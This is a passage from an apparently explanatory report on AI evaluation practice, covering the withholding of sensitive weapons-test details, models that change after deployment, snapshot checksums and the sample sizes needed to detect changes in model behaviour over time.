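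Some details of weapons-related evaluations could help an attacker, mainly the questions, the answers and the methods for getting around safeguards. A report can state which variant was tested without including any of these. However, if it gives scores with and without a filter, a large gap between them could show an attacker that the filter is worth breaking.

In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer withhold the sensitive information without losing credit if it gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party then provides a statement for the model report. The statement should name the snapshot and safeguards it covers, or readers could again attribute the result to the wrong model.

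### Models that change without notice

The variant is hardest to report when the developer changes a deployed model after the test. The developer may release new weights under the old product name. They may also change a filter or system prompt but not the weights, so even a correct snapshot label may no longer fully describe the product.

Leaderboard policies only partly ensure that a listed model stays the same. LMArena explains that its May 2025 policy required services hosting another company's model to keep it unchanged while it was listed, but had no such rule for developers hosting their own models. The 2026 policy requires developers to keep a launched model's API available for at least 30 days, but access under the same name doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

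The test date is therefore essential for any model accessed over the internet. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests, proposes "Fairness Cards" that include evaluation dates and numbered prompt versions, so testers can compare a system over time. The cards also cover refusals and access.

A tester using open weights can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same weights. Outsiders have no equivalent check for a closed model, but its developer can help by offering fixed snapshots through the API and publishing a dated list of changes to filters and system prompts.

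Testers can still look for changes in the model's behaviour by repeating a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. The set has to be fairly large, because at 75% accuracy on 200 questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily pass unnoticed. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. If the score moves by clearly more than the standard error, the tester should publish a new entry with a new date and keep the old one, since the earlier score still describes the model that users had at the time.
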